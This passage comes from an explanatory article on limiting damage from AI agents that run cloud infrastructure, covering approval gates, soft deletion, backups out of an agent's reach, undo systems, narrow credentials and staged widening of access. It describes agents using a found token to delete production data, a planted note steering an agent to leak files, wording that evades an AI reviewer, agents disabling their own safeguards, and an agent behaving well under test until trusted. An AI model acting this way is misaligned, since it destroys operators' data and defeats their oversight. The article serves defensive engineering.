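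A company still shouldn't count an AI reviewer as the second person in two-person approval, because the reviewer may share the agent's faults. Attackers can also look for wording that gets past it. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial cases, the reviewer missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it.

### Harmless steps that add up

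A gate that examines one operation at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted note misleads the agent into copying the full invoices into a file, and the agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

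In infrastructure, a similar sequence might start with an agent shortening the time for which a company keeps backups, to save money. The old backups expire automatically. Two weeks later, the agent asks to delete a database that looks unused. Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost $20,000 with good backups and $2 million without them. At the error and detection rates used earlier, reviewing the request would be worth $60 in the first case and $6,000 in the second. A gate that takes its loss figures from a fixed list would assign the same loss in both cases, so it needs to check the state of the backups when the request arrives.

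The test for destructive operations would have stopped this sequence at the first step, because shortening the backup period weakens the means of recovery. But a reviewer who saw only that step might reasonably have approved it to save money, since the danger is clear only when both changes are seen together.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares the combined effect of an agent's steps with the user's original limits. In tests with two small language models, a gate based on this monitor cut the number of forbidden actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the gate, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

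The monitor detected 86 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps when the record was complete, but 64 per cent when part of it was missing. Human reviewers also had trouble when a violation depended on a link across several steps, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the plain log or the version organised around the consequence.

The problem is harder in infrastructure because a sequence of steps may take weeks and involve several agents and people, each with a separate approval, so no single reviewer sees all the steps. Operators can partly avoid reconstructing the sequence by checking the resulting state instead. In this example, a daily report of every production database without a recent backup elsewhere would reveal the danger before the agent asked to delete anything, whoever had made the earlier changes.

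## What limits the damage when a wrong action goes through?

A backup stored elsewhere still helps when both the agent and the person who approved its request are wrong. Operators can prepare for that case by making actions reversible or restricting the agent's account so that a wrong action fails or affects little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees. The PocketOS agent's token permitted an action that nobody could reverse through the API.

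### Soft deletion

A system with soft deletion hides deleted data but keeps it for a set period. Until the end of April 2026, Railway did this for deletions through its dashboard but not through its API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks Railway to restore a volume that disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replies that the deletion is permanent.

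Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

During the window, programs can't use the volume normally. Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators, and opening it cancels the deletion, according to an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. According to another automated reply, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, neither the customer nor Railway's staff can shorten the window. This inconveniences someone who wants a volume gone, but it also means that an agent has no setting to skip the delay.

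Other companies protect volumes in similar ways. Lenovo's *Protection against accidental volume deletion* describes a queue that holds deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* announces a 2026 change that makes the service take a snapshot (a copy of a disk's contents at one moment) before it deletes a volume.

Soft deletion only works if someone notices the loss in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, Railway's window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. PocketOS would have noticed in time, because its customers were without their booking records by Saturday. If only a monthly billing job reads a database, a company might not notice its loss for weeks.

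### Backups beyond the agent's reach

Backups stored on the same volume as the data, as PocketOS's were, help after a bad edit, but a request that deletes the volume can delete the backups too.

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests that a backup service could refuse all destructive requests from customer accounts, including those of administrators and backup programs. The customer would arrange any exception through a separate channel agreed beforehand. The advice is meant to protect backups from ransomware attackers, who destroy or encrypt data to extort money. It also suits AI agents, since in both cases a powerful account may send destructive requests that its owner doesn't want.

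The NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number. If a service keeps only the latest ten, an attacker can push out the good copies by making ten corrupted ones. An agent stuck in a loop could do the same by accident. Encryption keys also need protection from deletion, because a backup is useless without the key that decrypts it.

A company can keep backups that its own administrators can't delete, but it has to choose the right kind of lock. AWS offers two for backup vaults. Users with sufficient permissions can remove a governance-mode lock, so it doesn't restrain an agent with full administrative access. Once a compliance-mode lock takes effect, neither the account's root user nor AWS can remove it. AWS requires a cooling-off period of at least 72 hours before the lock takes effect, which gives the customer time to find mistakes. A customer who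 sets the retention period to ten years instead of ten days and doesn't notice in that time will have to keep the backups for ten years.

### Stratus: undoing a failed repair

An agent repairing a fault may change many settings before it finds that it has made the service worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reverses such attempts automatically. The system, which also appeared in the SREGym results, has four agents. Two detect and diagnose faults and have read-only access, a third carries out repairs, and a fourth can undo them.

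Stratus first needs a measure of how bad the situation is. Chen and colleagues define it as

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service-level agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A service-level agreement is a promise to users, for example about response times, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. With all weights at 1, six alerts, two broken agreements and one unhealthy machine give a severity of 9. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite. Each repair attempt then goes as follows:

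1. Stratus locks out its other agents that can write, and records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. Stratus measures the severity again and keeps the changes if it is no higher than before.
4. If the severity is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

If the fault remains, Stratus can try a different plan, up to nine more times. No attempt can leave the severity higher than it was at the start, so no series of attempts can either. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression. The rule allows changes that leave the severity the same, so it does not guarantee their further claim that the agent keeps improving the system. It also does not limit the severity during an attempt. In one of their examples, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and users would notice the difference.

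Stratus keeps a list of its changes with the earlier state of each Kubernetes object, and its undo agent works backwards through the list without making judgements of its own. Kubernetes then adjusts the running programs to match the restored descriptions. This recovers settings, software versions and the number of copies of a service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the internal state of applications and interactions with outside systems are harder to restore.

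The guarantee holds only if the undo is exact, so Stratus has to block any action it can't undo. It forbids deleting a namespace, and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. It also rejects interactive sessions and chained commands, partly because it can't check every combination in advance.

The severity measure can't replace these bans. If the agent deleted the monthly billing database, no alert would sound and Stratus would keep the change. Even if an alert did sound, recreating the volume from its description would produce an empty disk. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not catch every destructive command, and the guarantee fails for any command the rules miss. The guarantee also assumes that nobody else makes changes. If an engineer edits the same object during an attempt, the undo may erase the engineer's work.

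Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o on repair problems from two benchmarks, and then removed its undo and its retries.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Stratus | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent with GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next. Undo made no difference on ITBench, where a restart is often enough to pass. Retries also slowed Stratus, which averaged 13.5 minutes per problem on AIOpsLab, compared with under four for the best other agent.

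The benchmarks are small and the model is old. Clark and colleagues ran Stratus on newer models in their SREGym tests, but their results don't show how much undo contributed. Chen and colleagues measured how many faults Stratus repaired but not how often undo restored the exact earlier state, so their evidence that undo helps with repairs is better than their evidence that it is safe.

### Undo in everyday use

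*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examines 128 public reports of people relying on the recovery features of agent software in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one, 45 described a failure, and 10 were unclear. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. One user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

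These numbers are not failure rates, because for 98 of the reports the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something breaks. Most of the products are also coding tools, not systems for running live infrastructure. The cases do show that before relying on an undo feature, an operator should test whether it reverses all of the agent's changes and nobody else's.

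### Narrow credentials that expire

Confinement limits what a wrong action can reach. An operator can issue a credential for a single task and have it expire when the task should be finished. The PocketOS token was long-lived and covered the whole account. If it had expired after eight hours, the limit for elevated rights in Microsoft's system, it would almost certainly have been useless by the time the agent found it. Abdelwahab says Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach.

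Any credential that lasts long enough to be useful also lasts long enough for a nine-second deletion, so it has to be limited in what it permits as well as short-lived. The Microsoft system that Malik and colleagues describe checks requests at five levels: the platform, the tool, the function, the values of the arguments and the circumstances. One rule can let a role update configurations except in environments whose names start with "prod-". Another can limit a role to three data centres, or to ten devices during an active incident.

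Rules that list what is forbidden can miss things. For example, the pattern "prod-" doesn't match an environment called "production-db" or "customer-live". A rule that lists permitted data centres will refuse a new one until someone adds it, but that is usually the less harmful mistake. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that text patterns can't express every restriction.

Over eight months, the system detected 47 attempts to gain higher privileges and blocked all of them. Most refusals came from checking argument values, so checking only which tools an agent may use would have let many of these requests through. The system wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations, or one or two a day if that rate applies to the agents' 450 daily operations. Each check took 3.2 milliseconds on average.

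The system recorded no unauthorised writes, but this means only that no write exceeded its permissions. A permitted write to the wrong device would not count as unauthorised, and the 47 would not include any attempt that the system failed to detect.

The layout of the infrastructure can also confine an agent. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, was meant to compare a list of forbidden commands with an interface that gives agents no way to take certain kinds of damaging action. No agent damaged a neighbouring customer's network in any run, so the tests could not show which approach was safer. The paper attributes this to the separation between the customers' networks.

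### Rate limits and circuit breakers

When an agent repeats a mistake, the damage depends on how fast it works and how long people take to notice. An agent that applies a faulty setting to one server a second will reach 180 servers if monitoring takes three minutes to raise an alarm. If its account can change only ten servers per incident, the other 170 are unaffected. Malik and colleagues set a quota for each agent and each tool.

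A circuit breaker goes further and stops the agent when a measurement passes a threshold, such as three failed repairs in a row. It then hands the incident to the engineer on duty. It must also withdraw the credentials of any sub-agents, or they may keep working.

Stopping an agent halfway can do harm. One of Chen and colleagues' example repairs reduces a service to zero copies, patches it and then starts three copies. A breaker that trips after the first step leaves the service off. The breaker should therefore undo the unfinished attempt, or at least show the engineer which steps have already run.

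A quota on deletions should count volumes, gigabytes or affected customers rather than requests, and in production it can be zero. PocketOS lost its volume to a single request, so a limit on the number of requests would not have prevented the loss.

### One wrong deletion, safeguard by safeguard

Suppose an online shop takes 100 orders an hour, day and night. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an agent clearing out the staging environment asks to delete twelve volumes. One is mislabeled and holds the shop's production database. The reviewer approves the list. The table shows what each safeguard would save if every safeguard above it were missing or had failed.

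| Safeguard | Result | What the shop loses | How the safeguard can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential valid only for staging | Control plane refuses the request | Nothing | The agent finds a broader token |
| Rule against deleting any volume that production programs have open | Control plane refuses the request | Nothing | No program has the volume open at that moment |
| Quota of three deletions an hour | At least nine volumes survive the first hour | The database, if it is among the first three | The agent deletes the database first |
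| Soft deletion for 48 hours | An engineer restores the volume | Orders that customers could not place during the outage | Nobody acts before Sunday evening |
| Hourly snapshots in the same account | An engineer restores the latest one | Also up to 100 recorded orders | The agent's credential can delete snapshots |
| Daily backup in a separate account | An engineer restores the latest one | Also up to 2,400 recorded orders | The backup job stopped working weeks ago |
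| None of these | Staff rebuild the orders from payment records and emails | Whatever those records leave out | |

A calculation with invented rates shows why several safeguards help. Suppose narrow rights prevent 95 per cent of wrong deletions, soft deletion allows 90 per cent of the rest to be undone, and separate backups restore 98 per cent of what remains. Of 10,000 attempted wrong deletions, 500 go through, 50 of those are not undone before the recovery window closes, and one causes a permanent loss.

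This assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that in another 50 cases the agent can remove the safeguards and does, for instance because someone told it to delete a project "and everything that belongs to it". Permanent losses then rise from one to 51, and 50 of them happen because the agent controlled its own safeguards.

### What a rollback can't recover

Undo works only on systems that the operator controls. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, has a separate category for actions whose effects may already have reached the outside world, even though the software can restore the agent's own state. If an agent publishes a file that contains a password, the company can change the password. If the file contains customers' home addresses, the company can remove it, but people may already have read it. The company can correct a mistaken email, but the recipient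 may have acted on the original. If an agent switches off the cooling in a server room and the machines overheat, turning it back on won't repair them.

Compensation offsets some outside effects with a second action, such as a refund for a wrong charge. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that follows it into every file, database and web service it touches. A coordinating program could then reverse each change, using a snapshot if one exists and compensation otherwise. Hapuarachchi found evaluations of compensation in three research systems, but none of the 38 products offered it for the effects of an agent's actions.

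Compensation can also go wrong, for example when an agent orders a refund twice because the first confirmation got lost. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first request did not go through, or if repeating it has no further effect. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' ability to recover, found severe duplication when acknowledgements got lost, although its main tests used two small models. It's safer to hold outgoing messages and payments in an outbox until a check is complete, so people can cancel them before they are sent.

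Even data that the operator controls may come back incomplete. Railway lets customers schedule daily backups, which it keeps for 6 days, and weekly ones, which it keeps for 27. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes some records and nobody notices for ten days. By then, all the daily backups lack those records. The newest good copy is a weekly one that may be seven days older than the deletion, so restoring the whole volume could erase up to 17 days of work. Engineers can instead restore the old copy beside the live database and transfer only the missing records, but this takes longer and requires them to know which records are missing.

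A restored database may also not match the records in other systems. In the shop example, the payment company has still charged the customers whose orders disappeared. Someone has to compare the two sets of records before the shop ships goods or sends refunds.

### Which safeguards need a separate authority

An administrator who can change a safeguard is not confined by it. If an agent has full administrative access, people or systems outside its reach therefore have to control:

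- backups, the period for which the company keeps them, and their encryption keys;
- the service that issues credentials, and the rules it applies;
- the circuit breaker, its thresholds, and the means of withdrawing the agent's rights;
- a copy of the logs, and the channel through which alerts reach people;
- the right to close the cloud account, and an emergency account for getting back in.

Two roles in one cloud account are not separate if the agent can edit both. The other authority needs its own accounts, and none of its credentials may be stored on machines that the agent administers. A small company without a second team can rely on its provider for part of this separation. For example, the customer's own administrators cannot override Railway's fixed 48-hour window or AWS's compliance-mode lock.

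The separation also needs testing. An engineer can try to delete a test backup using the agent's credentials, and the attempt should fail. The NCSC recommends regularly testing whether backups can be restored, and sending an alert whenever someone tries to change how long the service keeps them, even if the attempt fails.

An agent can do much of the work of running backups without the right to delete them. It can create copies, check that they are complete and practise restoring them on a spare machine. The backup service can remove old copies on a schedule that someone other than the agent has set.

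## How can access be widened in stages?

An agent that makes and tests backups but cannot delete them already does part of an administrator's job. An operator can widen its access by first granting rights that would do little harm if misused, then adding others as evidence of its reliability builds up. Published proposals divide this process differently, but most of what they describe fits into five stages.

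| Stage | Credentials | Who acts | What people record | What permits promotion | What forces demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Read-only, without secrets | Engineers, who don't see the agent's proposals | Time-stamped proposals, the engineers' actions, the outcomes | Reviewers judge most proposals right and none disastrous | Any attempt to get more access ends the trial |
| Read-only diagnosis | The same | Engineers, who see the agent's diagnosis | The diagnosis, its evidence, the cause that engineers confirmed | Diagnoses hold up when engineers check them independently | Repeated confident errors, or engineers who stop checking |
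| Proposals that people execute | The same, plus dry runs and change requests | An engineer, using their own credentials | The exact proposal, the engineer's edits, whether service recovered | Engineers rarely need to correct one class of proposal | A proposal aimed at the wrong system |
| Bounded action | Short-lived rights for listed operations | The agent, within limits | Every call, the earlier state, whether service recovered | A low failure rate in each class, and an undo that works in drills | An action outside the task, a failed undo, a new model |
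| Supervised full access | Administrative rights, except over the safeguards | The agent, while people monitor it and approve destructive operations | Everything, in logs the agent can't change | Last stage | An attempt to weaken monitoring, logs or backups, or nobody free to supervise |

### What each stage adds

Shadow operation and read-only diagnosis can use the same credentials. In shadow operation, the agent's proposals go into a file that on-call engineers don't see, so reviewers can compare them with the engineers' independent decisions. In read-only diagnosis, engineers see the agent's diagnosis, which can save them time but also influences what they do.

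Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, regard read-only diagnosis as a useful stopping point in its own right. They work mainly at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. An agent there searched two years of archived data to count how often the controllers of the beam position monitors had failed, and identified the worst units for repair, without needing permission to change anything.

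The same paper recommends recording the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised execution and the verified recovery separately. An agent can find the right cause and propose the wrong repair, and a command can finish without restoring the service. If the record contained only "incident closed", both would look like successes. Du and colleagues also want the record to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed, because an empty error log doesn't show that a server is healthy if the program collecting the errors has stopped.

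When people execute the agent's proposals, their corrections are the most useful evidence. Suppose an agent proposes restarting the wrong one of two similar services, and the engineer corrects the name before running the command. The outage ends normally, but the agent would have restarted the wrong service if allowed to act, so the proposal was a failure.

An agent can be given elevated permissions for a single operation instead of holding them permanently. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for example, can be set up with read-only access, so that it asks an administrator to authorise a restart. It uses the administrator's permissions for that operation and then returns to its own. An administrator has to be available to authorise the request.

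Full access can have an expiry date too. If the rights lapse every month unless someone renews them, an agent that people forget about will lose full access.

### Checking that a stage is real

An agent can have more access than the name of its mode implies. Microsoft's 2025 documentation described three modes for its agent. In the read-only mode, the agent had reader access to most services, but in a few cases it needed contributor access to read configuration data. Contributor access normally includes the right to make changes. An operator who wants a read-only stage therefore has to check the credential's permissions as well as the mode setting.

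The approval rule and the permission are separate controls in the current product as well. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the run mode determines whether the agent asks before acting, while permissions determine which resources it can reach. An agent that has to ask first may still have broad permissions, and then only the approval mechanism prevents it from using them.

Du and colleagues prefer to separate read access from write access at a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, where no change to the agent's code can lift a restriction. Another tool they describe at the facility has no such separation. It lets agents operate Bluesky, the software that runs experiments, and its commands for setting a device or running a procedure take effect immediately. The designers left approval to the program that runs the agent. If that program has no approval step, the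 agent moves real hardware without review, whatever stage of access its operators believe it has reached.

### Scoring shadow operation

To score an agent in shadow operation, a team gives it the same alerts and telemetry as the engineers on call. The agent must record its diagnosis, the exact command it would run and the target before it can see what the engineers do. Reviewers then compare this record with the engineers' actions and the outcome, preferably without knowing which proposal came from the agent.

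Agreement with the engineers is easy to count, but it is an imperfect measure of whether the agent is right. Suppose the agent and the engineers chose the same action in 170 of 200 incidents, but reviewers found that both were wrong in 12 of these because they had followed the same outdated instructions. In the other 30 incidents, the agent was right in 9. The agent was therefore right in 167 incidents (170 − 12 + 9). That is close to the 170 agreements, but counting agreements treated 12 errors as successes and 9 good proposals as failures.

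The harm that each of the 33 wrong proposals would have done also matters. If 31 of them would have wasted a few minutes and two would have deleted a volume in use, the agent isn't ready to delete volumes, even though it was right 83.5 per cent of the time.

Reviewers can't always tell whether the engineer or the agent was right, because nobody carried out the agent's proposal. Suppose an engineer restarted a service and it recovered, but the agent had proposed rolling it back to the previous version. The rollback might have removed the underlying defect, or it might have made things worse if the older version could no longer read the database. The team can test the rollback in staging, but staging may lack the dependency that would have caused the trouble.

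Repairs with several steps are even harder to score. When the engineer takes a different first step from the one the agent proposed, the agent's second proposal responds to a situation that its own first step might never have produced. Shadow operation mostly tests single decisions, so operators learn little about how an agent recovers from its own mistakes, which is one of the main things they want to know before granting write access.

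Rare emergencies may not occur during the trial. If a company has a major outage twice a year on average, and outages occur at random, an eight-week trial has about a 74 per cent chance of containing none. Teams can partly make up for this by replaying old incidents and introducing faults into a test system. They have to remove the old incident reports from the agent's notes first, or the agent may look up the answer.

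### How many clean operations are enough?

Once an agent acts, its operators can count its failures. If they find none, they can put an upper limit on how often it fails, but that limit is weaker than most people expect.

Let p be the true failure rate for some kind of operation, and suppose that operations succeed or fail independently. The chance of n operations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

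(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean operations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 600 days |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the record can't show that. At 50 operations a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent means one failure every two days on average, and six days without a failure are just enough to rule out a rate that high at the 95 per cent confidence level. An agent that failed half as often would still have about a 22 per cent chance of going six days without a failure.

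One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that wanted to support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent would need about 474 operations in total instead of 300.

If the team restarts its count after each failure, even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent will eventually complete 300 clean operations in a row. On average this takes about 1,940 operations, or 39 days at 50 a day. The team would then promote an agent that had failed about 19 times and was no better than at the start. Restarting the count makes sense only if someone has changed the agent in a way that should prevent the failure, and even then the earlier failures should stay in the record.

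Several other things can make a clean record look stronger than it is:

- Operations may not be independent. If 300 restarts consist of 30 groups of ten almost identical cases, they may tell the team little more than 30 restarts would, and the bound is then nearly 10 per cent.
- Failures may go unnoticed. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.
- The record may mix easy and hard operations. If 290 of the 300 were restarts and 10 were network changes, the bound for network changes alone is about 26 per cent.

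A working undo can make it safer to promote an agent, as a longer clean record can. Suppose a wrong configuration change costs $50,000. After 300 clean changes, the expected loss could be as high as 1 per cent of this, or $500 per change. Another 29,700 clean changes would reduce that limit to $5. So would an undo that reliably limits the cost of a mistake to $500. Building and testing the undo will often take much less time than the 600 days needed for the extra changes.

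### Demotion and re-testing

If an agent acts outside its task, operators should reduce its access before they investigate. Leaving the access in place risks a repeat, while withdrawing it usually causes only delay. How much to withdraw depends on what the agent did. An agent that restarted the wrong service can go back to proposing restarts, but one that tried to switch off logging should lose all write access.

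A system outside the agent has to demote it by cancelling its credentials. AWS's guidance on agent security, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes it, calls for systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when they detect a security event. The company also needs people who can take over the work. Engineers who haven't repaired a service by hand for a year may hesitate to demote the agent that does the repairs, so it helps to run the service without the agent occasionally.

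An agent needs re-testing when its model changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. A new version may be better on average but worse at one type of operation. The agent's record and the 3/n bound based on it apply only to the model, instructions and tools used for those n operations. Du and colleagues observe that models, and the programs that run them, change within weeks to months, so few agents will stay the same for the 600 days that a bound of 0.01 per cent requires.

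The old record still has some value, because the permissions, undo mechanisms and monitoring have not changed. To test the new model, a team can give it stored incidents and compare its decisions with those that reviewers have already judged. If it does no worse on any of 1,000 incidents, the team can be fairly confident that it would do worse on fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar ones. The team can then run the model in shadow operation for a short period before restoring the agent's rights one class at a time. The operator has to know when the model changes, so it needs to ask the supplier to keep the version fixed or announce updates.

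A change in the environment also makes an agent's record a less reliable guide in the same way. Suppose a company buys a competitor whose engineers used names beginning with "test" for volumes that later went into production. An agent that has correctly deleted thousands of volumes may now delete live data, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Some agents also change themselves by keeping notes from one session to the next. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends continuously checking, independently of the agent's own reports, that the agent still behaves as it did when its operators approved it. It also recommends saving copies of the agent's memory so that people can restore an earlier state.

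### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

What an agent can do is separate from what it may do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, build a framework on this distinction for ExxonMobil, where they work. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need approval for it.

The framework rates capability from C1, a simple model or tool, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation independently. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

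- At A1, the agent carries out a small task each time a person calls it.
- At A2, it gives advice and people do the work.
- At A3, it carries out tasks with several steps under supervision. Its actions need approval, a way to reverse them, or some other means of limiting the harm.
- At A4, people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps, and some actions may be irreversible.
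- At A5, people set policies and the agent makes the decisions.

An organisation first assesses the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level worth considering. It then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and lowers the level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation has to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems that ExxonMobil uses. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and complete the whole job from a general request, which makes it C4, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other programs use. The second helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only advise (A2), because installing equipment of the wrong size at the bottom of a well is hard to undo.

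Because capability and permission have separate ratings, the company can move the data system between A2 and A3 without reassessing its abilities. Zheng and colleagues envisage starting at A2, advancing to A3 after improving rollback, and returning to A2 if conditions change. Better infrastructure can therefore justify promotion even if the agent itself hasn't improved.

The framework doesn't define how much evidence a promotion needs and leaves the decision to ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires. The paper includes no error figures for either level, so its two examples show how the company assigns levels but not whether the levels prevent harm. The data system is allowed to act partly because its repairs are reversible, but this reason is weaker than it looks. According to the paper, a bad repair could damage data silently, and people can reverse such damage only after they notice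 it.

### Why PegasusAI Studio keeps asking

PegasusAI Studio is a web service through which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. A demand for evidence is central to its policy. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the agent makes changes itself but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it makes changes without asking for confirmation.

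The service runs at "approve" by default. The agent may read freely and edit files in the user's own project folders. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because its own settings are stored there and changing them could remove the need to ask. It must also ask every time it submits a computation, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

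The developers say they have not moved any class of action to autopilot. The agent can already read and edit project files without approval, so this claim applies only to actions that still need it. Their reason is that they lack evidence that the agent can carry out those actions reliably without human correction.

To get this evidence, Studio records each failed computation, whether the user asked the agent for help, whether the user ran the computation again, and how the new run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. When Thareja and colleagues wrote their paper, they had no answers from users to evaluate, but they did have individual successes. In one, the agent repaired a reconstruction of the first black-hole image after two failed runs, and all 55 jobs in the third run succeeded. But the developers chose the cases themselves, and most users so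 far have been developers or collaborators.

These records will be useful for judging repairs but less useful for judging harm. A user who reports that the agent fixed a computation may not have noticed that it also changed something else. The agent also works under the user's identity, so the scheduler's log attributes its jobs to the user. That makes the user accountable, but calculating the agent's failure rate requires matching those jobs with Studio's other records.

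### Earned autonomy and the scientific facilities

The Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, broadly agrees with Studio's developers. Its companion report on agents says operators should relax approval requirements only when an agent has demonstrated reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Like the ExxonMobil framework, it sets no threshold. It also says governance lags behind how organisations now grant and adjust autonomy.

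Du and colleagues propose a more specific order for a shared control system covering a facility's networks, servers and instruments. Agents would first read inventories and observations, then propose changes for people to review, and only later carry out selected procedures with authorisation. Before connecting a service, its owners would have to define which actions are allowed, what happens if an action fails or someone cancels it, who settles conflicts between agents, and what evidence shows success. This is still a plan, and the facility hasn't yet built the central hub it depends on.

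After a procedure has worked once, the plan requires experts to review it before others use it. An agent must also check that the conditions match before applying it elsewhere, and it can't treat an approval it remembers from last time as authorisation for the next action.

### What vendors and governments recommend

The commercial products widen access in a similar way but set fewer conditions. Microsoft tells customers of Azure SRE Agent to start in Review mode, in which the agent proposes actions and a person approves them, and to move to Autonomous mode "when you're confident in the pattern". A third mode, ReadOnly, is for agents that only monitor. Microsoft recommends Review for production systems and critical infrastructure. Only users with the Administrator role can approve an action, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. AWS also required approval for each write when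 it first gave its agent write access.

| What the agent does | ExxonMobil | PegasusAI Studio | Du and colleagues' plan | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises while people make the changes | A2 | Assist | First two steps | ReadOnly |
| Makes changes under supervision or with approval | A3 | Approve | Third step, for selected procedures | Review |
| Makes changes without approval of each one | A4 and A5 | Autopilot | No such step | Autonomous |

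None of the four has a separate level for shadow operation. An organisation that follows them will therefore show engineers the agent's advice from the start, which makes it harder to tell how good the advice is apart from its influence on the engineers.

National cybersecurity agencies have been more cautious than the vendors. On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance recommends using agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and introducing them gradually, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. TechInformed reports that organisations should begin with such tasks before giving agents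 more autonomy.

The six agencies also warn against granting broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this advice supports the early stages and rules out the last one for any important production system. According to the Singapore Consensus, recommendations from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology go further and prohibit agents from using administrator privileges. Neither document is legally binding, but a company that gave an agent full access to a critical system would be acting against both.

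### Agents that behave differently with more rights

A sceptic can object that a clean record at one stage, however long, doesn't show how an agent will behave at the next, because even 30,000 clean restarts don't test actions the agent couldn't yet take. The agent might recognise that people are testing it and behave well until it has more power. Even without such a plan, an agent that has to ask for help to delete a volume may see no reason to ask once it can delete the volume itself.

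The objection is sound, and better statistics can't answer it, because the 3/n rule holds only if future operations resemble past ones. The Singapore Consensus makes it a research priority to develop tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Its recommendations for managing agents leave out the risk that an agent working exactly as engineered effectively pursues a misaligned goal.

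Operators can make tests more like the next stage. They can leave a token for a decoy account where the agent will come across it, as PocketOS unintentionally did with a real token. If the agent uses the decoy token, it fails the test without doing damage. If it doesn't, the team learns less, since the agent may have recognised the decoy. Operators can also grant the new rights first in an isolated copy of the system, which at least shows what the agent does when nothing prevents a deletion.

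Such tests catch careless agents better than deceptive ones. Against a deceptive agent, an operator has to rely on limits that work however the agent behaves, especially backups and logs beyond its reach. Staged access reduces the damage from ordinary errors and gives people time to notice a bad tendency that appears early, but it does not prevent an agent that hides such a tendency from reaching the last stage.

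### Pressure to move faster

Widening access in stages costs money long before it brings the full benefit. Six days of clean operation are easy to justify to a manager, but 600 are not, and a competitor may already be advertising faster repairs. If the criteria for the next stage are vague, a team under pressure to finish can always say that it is "confident in the pattern" and widen access early.

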